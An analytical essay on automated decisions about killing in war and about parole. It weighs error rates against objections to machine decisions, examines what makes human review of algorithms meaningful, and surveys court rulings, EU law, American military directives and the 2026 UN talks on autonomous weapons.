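For objections that can be outweighed, we can work out how serious they would need to be. Let W be the wrong of killing someone by mistake, and d the additional wrong of having a machine, rather than a person, decide to kill someone. Suppose that soldiers choose wrongly in 10 of every 100 killings and the machine in 5. Using the machine prevents five wrongful deaths and adds the wrong d to all 100 killings. We should prefer the soldiers only if 100d is greater than 5W, or:

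d > W/20

In other words, 20 killings by machine instead of by soldiers would have to be worse than one additional wrongful death. That is very hard to believe when the soldiers would have killed the same fighters anyway. But if soldiers made only 2 mistakes in 1,000 and the machine made 1, the objection would need to be only a thousandth as serious as a wrongful death. We therefore need to know how often soldiers make mistakes, not only that the machine would halve them.

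The same calculation for parole gives a more intuitive result. Suppose that the panel wrongly holds 180 of 1,000 prisoners for three years and the program wrongly holds 90, without releasing a larger number of dangerous men. The loss of human judgement affects all 1,000, so to cancel out the benefit it would have to be at least as bad for each prisoner as 9% of three years' wrongful detention, or a little over three months. Many prisoners would probably rather face the program than wrongly spend another three months in prison. A state could ask them and let those who wanted a human panel have one, but it can't ask civilians in a war zone whether they would rather face enemy soldiers or machines.

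Someone who thinks dignity is absolute will reject these sums. Absolute rules often rest on the idea that we must not do wrong ourselves, even to stop others from doing something worse. For example, a doctor may not kill one patient to prevent a murderer from killing five. But that idea gives little help here, because the same army would do the killing either way. If it chooses soldiers over machines to avoid insulting enemy fighters, it will mistakenly kill more civilians, who also have dignity. I don't think any of the four objections can justify those additional deaths when the difference in errors is large and well established.

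A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors, because an army may attack more often if the machine is cheap and puts no troops at risk. A weapon that is wrong in 5% of 300 attacks makes 15 mistakes, while soldiers who are wrong in 10% of 100 attacks make 10. Leveringhaus expects autonomous weapons to encourage small, secret uses of force that the public never examines. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that these weapons would make killing routine and weaken the restraint of the people who order it. A fair comparison would therefore include the total number of people each policy would wrongly kill or detain, not just its error rate.

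Nearly all these objections also concern decisions to harm someone. A prisoner released by a program has little reason to complain that no one grasped the value of his life, although a later victim might want someone to answer for the release. If the program's advantage is that it recognises harmless men whom the panel would have kept in prison, the state could let it release them and have people make every decision to refuse release.

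## What a human in the loop must be able to do, and whether it works

Suppose a program may release prisoners but only a person may refuse release. A man the program rates as dangerous then depends on the official who reads his file. She might interview him, notice that the file contains somebody else's conviction, and release him, or she might glance at the score and sign the refusal. There is a human in the loop in both cases, so her presence alone does not protect him.

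### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A parole panel that receives a score is in this position, and so is an officer who must approve every target that software proposes. A human is on the loop if the machine acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Some warships have guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, which may arrive before anyone could approve a shot. A human is out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the machine has started, as with a drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses its radio link.

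These terms describe a person's place in the procedure, not how much control they have. An officer who can stop an attack and has ten minutes and a clear picture may have more control than one whose approval is required but who has only seconds to decide. A person can also be in the loop for some cases and out of it for others. Louisiana's parole board still votes on the prisoners whose cases it hears, but the law removed its discretion over anyone without a low-risk score.

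American military doctrine is moving from the first arrangement towards the second. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The guidance describes current practice as having a human in the loop and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

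### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 without a detailed theory of it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted an account of moral responsibility on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that he has made his own. They set two conditions:

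- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, whatever the person who laid it would have wanted. An officer who approves every name on a list without reading the files also fails it, even though he is the last person to act before the attack, because nothing in the files could have changed the outcome. If nobody has told him how often the list is wrong, he can't satisfy the tracing condition either.

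A rule can meet one condition without meeting the other. Calvin Alexander's blindness and clean record made no difference to whether Louisiana would give him a parole hearing, so the rule did not track reasons that most people would consider relevant. But we can trace the result to legislators who chose the rule and could have understood its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A weapon that reliably held fire when a civilian appeared might satisfy the tracking condition better than a frightened soldier would. Opponents of autonomous weapons may find this too permissive, since it allows a machine to select a victim whom no person has considered. The theory is also hard to apply, because no system responds to every relevant reason and the conditions don't specify how many are enough. Still, it offers a useful test, which is whether a good reason to spare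 someone would have changed what happened to him.

### What a reviewer needs

We can work out what a reviewer must do to be worth having. Suppose software judges 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. A reviewer reverses a share s of its 200 mistakes and a share r of its 800 correct decisions. If all errors are equally bad, she improves the results only if 200s is greater than 800r, so s must be more than four times r. For software with accuracy a, the condition is:

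s/r > a/(1 − a)

| Accuracy of the software | How many times likelier she must be to reverse a mistake than a correct decision |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

A reviewer can reverse a larger share of the software's mistakes than of its correct decisions and still make the results worse. If the software is 80% accurate, a reviewer who reverses half of its mistakes and 15% of its correct decisions will, in 1,000 cases, correct 100 and spoil 120. The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Reversing decisions at random would make the results worse with any software that is right more than half the time.

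To do better than that, she needs a way to tell the software's mistakes from its correct decisions. She won't often find one in the score and the facts behind it, because people are usually worse than formulas at combining the same facts. She needs independent information, such as an interview, a doctor's report or a picture from another camera. A summary written by the same software isn't independent, since it may repeat the error she is supposed to find.

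She also needs time to use that information. An officer who must review 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name that Lavender produced. And she needs the authority to stop the detention or attack.

Finally, the human in the loop must not suffer for rejecting the software's advice. Newspapers will blame her if she releases a man against that advice and he attacks somebody, but if she follows it and detains a harmless man, nobody will know he was harmless. Suppose she thinks a needless detention is as bad as a missed threat, so she should detain someone only if the risk is above 50%. If fear of blame doubles the weight she gives to a missed threat, her threshold falls to 33%, and she will detain a man with a 40% risk whom she thinks she should release.

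On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov had most of what a reviewer needs: independent evidence, a few minutes to consider it, and the authority to decide what to tell his superiors. They later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. People remember Petrov because he was right, so his case does not show how often reviewers succeed.

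### Judges who see a score

The Dane County trial is the best test so far of whether a score helps the judge who sees it. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared 948 cases in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation with 943 in which they did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time.

Judges who had not seen the recommendation made the decision it called for in 659 of 943 cases, which is also about 70%. Most of the agreement therefore probably arose because the judges and the tool were considering similar facts. Error rates also did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial could have missed a small effect, but it gives no evidence that judges benefited much from the score or deferred to it. Since the tool on its own did worse than the judges, limited influence may have been better for defendants.

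*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from the trial and suggested that the score might prevent unnecessarily harsh decisions about women while making judges stricter with men it rated as risky. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analyses found no significant effect for either sex or by race. The pattern in the preliminary data may therefore have been due to chance.

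People can also fail to make full use of a tool that predicts better than they do. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been. In a similar experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

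Green and Chen found that the score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. But participants responded to it unevenly, which led to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. An auditor who tested only the software would miss this disparity because it came from how people used the score.

Judges may depart from a score for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. At first, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

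Age was part of the explanation. Young defendants get high scores because they reoffend more, but judges were lenient with them, presumably because many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old. Judges were also more lenient than the score advised with defendants who were married or had jobs, and harsher with Black defendants. The last difference is probably bias, since it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would explain it.

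Older studies are more favourable to the tools. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that using a risk tool was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. If half of defendants went to prison before, a 37% fall in the odds would reduce the share to about 39%. But they considered the evidence weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a tool often changes other policies at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of those other changes.

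*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2025), a study of 62 bail judges, provides the most direct evidence on overrides. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most were no better than chance at choosing which cases to override. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address predicted little. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seemed to know which parts mattered. With six judges, some of the success may be due to chance, and the findings on how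 they decided are only suggestive.

Judges have few opportunities to learn which facts matter, because they seldom hear what happened to the people they released. A court could at least send every judge regular figures on outcomes for the people she released despite a high risk score.

### People who reverse a decision to kill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events they were supposed to respond to. Those with an aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to report them, although the instruments still showed what was happening.

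*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in simulated strikes. Participants decided from hard-to-read visual evidence whether a target was an enemy combatant or a civilian, and whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, and making the robot look and act more human increased trust only modestly.

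Worthless advice can make a person's decisions less accurate. Suppose someone identifies 70% of targets correctly. A robot disagrees with half of her answers at random, and she switches to its answer in 60% of those disagreements. Where the robot disagrees, her accuracy falls from 70% to 46%, and her overall accuracy falls from 70% to 58%.

The participants were volunteers in a simulation, not soldiers who had trained with the system. They were also uncertain and did not know that the robot's answers were guesses. Someone who can't see a target clearly may reasonably give weight to a second opinion. An army that supplied a robot adviser without testing its reliability, or without telling its soldiers how reliable it was, would bear much of the fault.

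*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, seems to suggest the opposite. No participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the participants faced moral dilemmas, and people who distrust a machine's moral judgement may still believe what it reports about a blurred image. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people don't always realise when they are deferring to a machine.

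Soldiers have deferred to machines in a real war. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew approved the launch, so there was a human in the loop, but they had about a minute to decide and little independent information. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault, which made the computer's mistake harder to catch.

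The courtroom and strike findings may differ because judges had more evidence of their own. A judge has the case file, arguments from two lawyers, and years of experience with similar defendants. Someone interpreting an unclear image has much less evidence to rely on when the machine disagrees. Lack of time probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many bail hearings last only a few minutes.

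The questions also differ. A judge who releases a man is partly deciding what risk the public should bear, and she may think a formula should not decide that. Whether the man in the picture is carrying a rifle is a question of fact, which a machine could plausibly be very good at answering. Judges also sign their decisions in public, while the participants in the simulation were not accountable to anyone.

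Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured influence. Holbrook and colleagues measured what people did after the machine contradicted an answer they had already given. The Wisconsin figure of 70% includes the cases in which the judge would have agreed anyway. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with the same group of people, so we don't know which matters most. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges have not shown much over-reliance so far, but that gives little reassurance about targeting.

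### Oversight as cover for a bad tool

Ben Green, who co-authored the experimental study on racial disparities, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He objected that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies still make questionable tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about a secret or inaccurate formula by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public then worries less about the tool, although nobody has shown that the person catches its mistakes.

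Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He does not propose removing people, so the reply that imperfect oversight is better than none is not an objection to his proposal. Louisiana's old parole board released Alonzo Allen despite his score because it could hear the warden's evidence about him, and a state that took Green's criticism as a reason to remove such boards would make matters worse.

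It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the agency, because it controls the tool, the staff and most of the data. This would sometimes keep useful software out of service while researchers tested it. That delay is easier to accept for software that would add to detention or killing than for software that would identify harmless people whom an agency is holding now.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, can end up taking the blame for what happened, even though they had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

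A fatal accident in Arizona fits her description fairly well. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

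Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so it may be fair to blame her. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, and people are bad at doing that for long periods. Blaming only her is unfair, and it gives the company less reason to change the arrangement.

The Pentagon's position carries the same risk. An official told the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. The official is right that software cannot bear responsibility. But an operator who has seconds to decide and has never seen the error rates does not meet the tracing condition, even if his name is in the log. The people more likely to meet it are those who tested the system, set its threshold and decided how many approvals he should get through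 in an hour.

### Designing a review that could work

Agencies often propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes some sense because a reviewer who starts with the score may look only for facts that fit it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting a computer's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less.

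Committing to an answer first is not enough, because the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation did so and still abandoned their answers. The rules must also cover what happens after a disagreement. A commander could require new evidence or a second officer before anyone changes "civilian" to "combatant", but let a reviewer make the opposite change immediately. That would make it harder to kill on the machine's advice than to hold fire. This approach makes most sense when waiting carries little risk, and less when an attack is already under way.

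Paperwork can unintentionally push reviewers to agree with a score. Many agencies require written reasons only when staff override the score, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. A prison could require reasons for every decision to detain, and refuse to accept the score as one of them. It could also review needless detentions, where they can be detected, as seriously as releases that go wrong.

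Agencies can test reviewers by planting errors. Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and record whether screeners notice. A parole service could occasionally give staff a file in which the score rests on another man's conviction, and reveal the test before any decision takes effect. A reviewer who missed all of 20 planted errors would probably have a true detection rate below 14%, because someone who caught 14% would miss 20 in a row only about 5% of the time. The method works for clerical mistakes and misidentified objects, but it can't show whether a reviewer recognises a wrong forecast, since nobody knows which forecasts about detained people are wrong.

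### What courts and European law require

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human discretion when it upheld Eric Loomis's six-year sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must be able to point to other factors that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the formula is a trade secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

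These rules give a judge a reason to doubt the score but no way to check it. Being told that a tool may be wrong, but not how often or in which direction, doesn't help her decide how much weight to give it in the case before her. Almost any criminal record also contains other factors she can cite, so the test can't distinguish a judge who reached her own decision from one who started with the score and looked for support, which is the situation Green worries about.

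Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. European data protection authorities have said that a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from the rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

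In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision.

The GDPR mostly doesn't apply to police and prison authorities when they deal with crime. A separate EU directive covers them. It prohibits solely automated decisions that harm someone unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A legislature could therefore permit many such decisions about prisoners, provided each prisoner can get a person to look at his case.

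Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to listing what a reviewer needs. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or override it, and stop the system. For automation bias, the article requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

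These duties were due to apply to parole and policing tools in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not protect the man in the field.

### What the American military requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not require commanders to approve each attack. An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets.

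The directive does require commanders and operators to use the weapons with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, as Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The original 2012 version already listed failures in human-machine interaction among the possible causes of unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Patriot crew's decision in 2003 was one such failure.

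The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews to keep up with AI. The update was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published one by late November. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing, sped up deployment, or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and can be shut down. Those limits may protect civilians more than an operator's hasty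 approval would. If a weapon can attack only within a stretch of sea that holds nothing but warships, its operator has far fewer mistakes to catch.

CSIS also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon is too narrow, because software now connects sensors, target selection and weapons into a chain that should itself be treated as a weapon system. If a program only recommends targets and an officer approves whatever it proposes, the chain works much like an autonomous weapon but isn't covered by the rules for one.

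### The UN talks

Other governments use different words for the control they want. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to appropriate "judgment and care", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. "Appropriate" lets each army decide how much human involvement a situation needs, possibly including none at the moment of attack. "Meaningful" sounds stricter, but states could interpret it almost as loosely without something like the tracking and tracing conditions.

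In November 2026 the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particularly harmful weapons, met in Geneva to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for them, but the proposal failed. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, the convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

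The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. The experts may recommend a binding protocol but have no mandate to negotiate one. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

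The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under such a treaty, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank or a missile, but an army could not use one to decide whether a person is a fighter. States that want to keep that option can block a treaty within the convention and could refuse to join one negotiated elsewhere.
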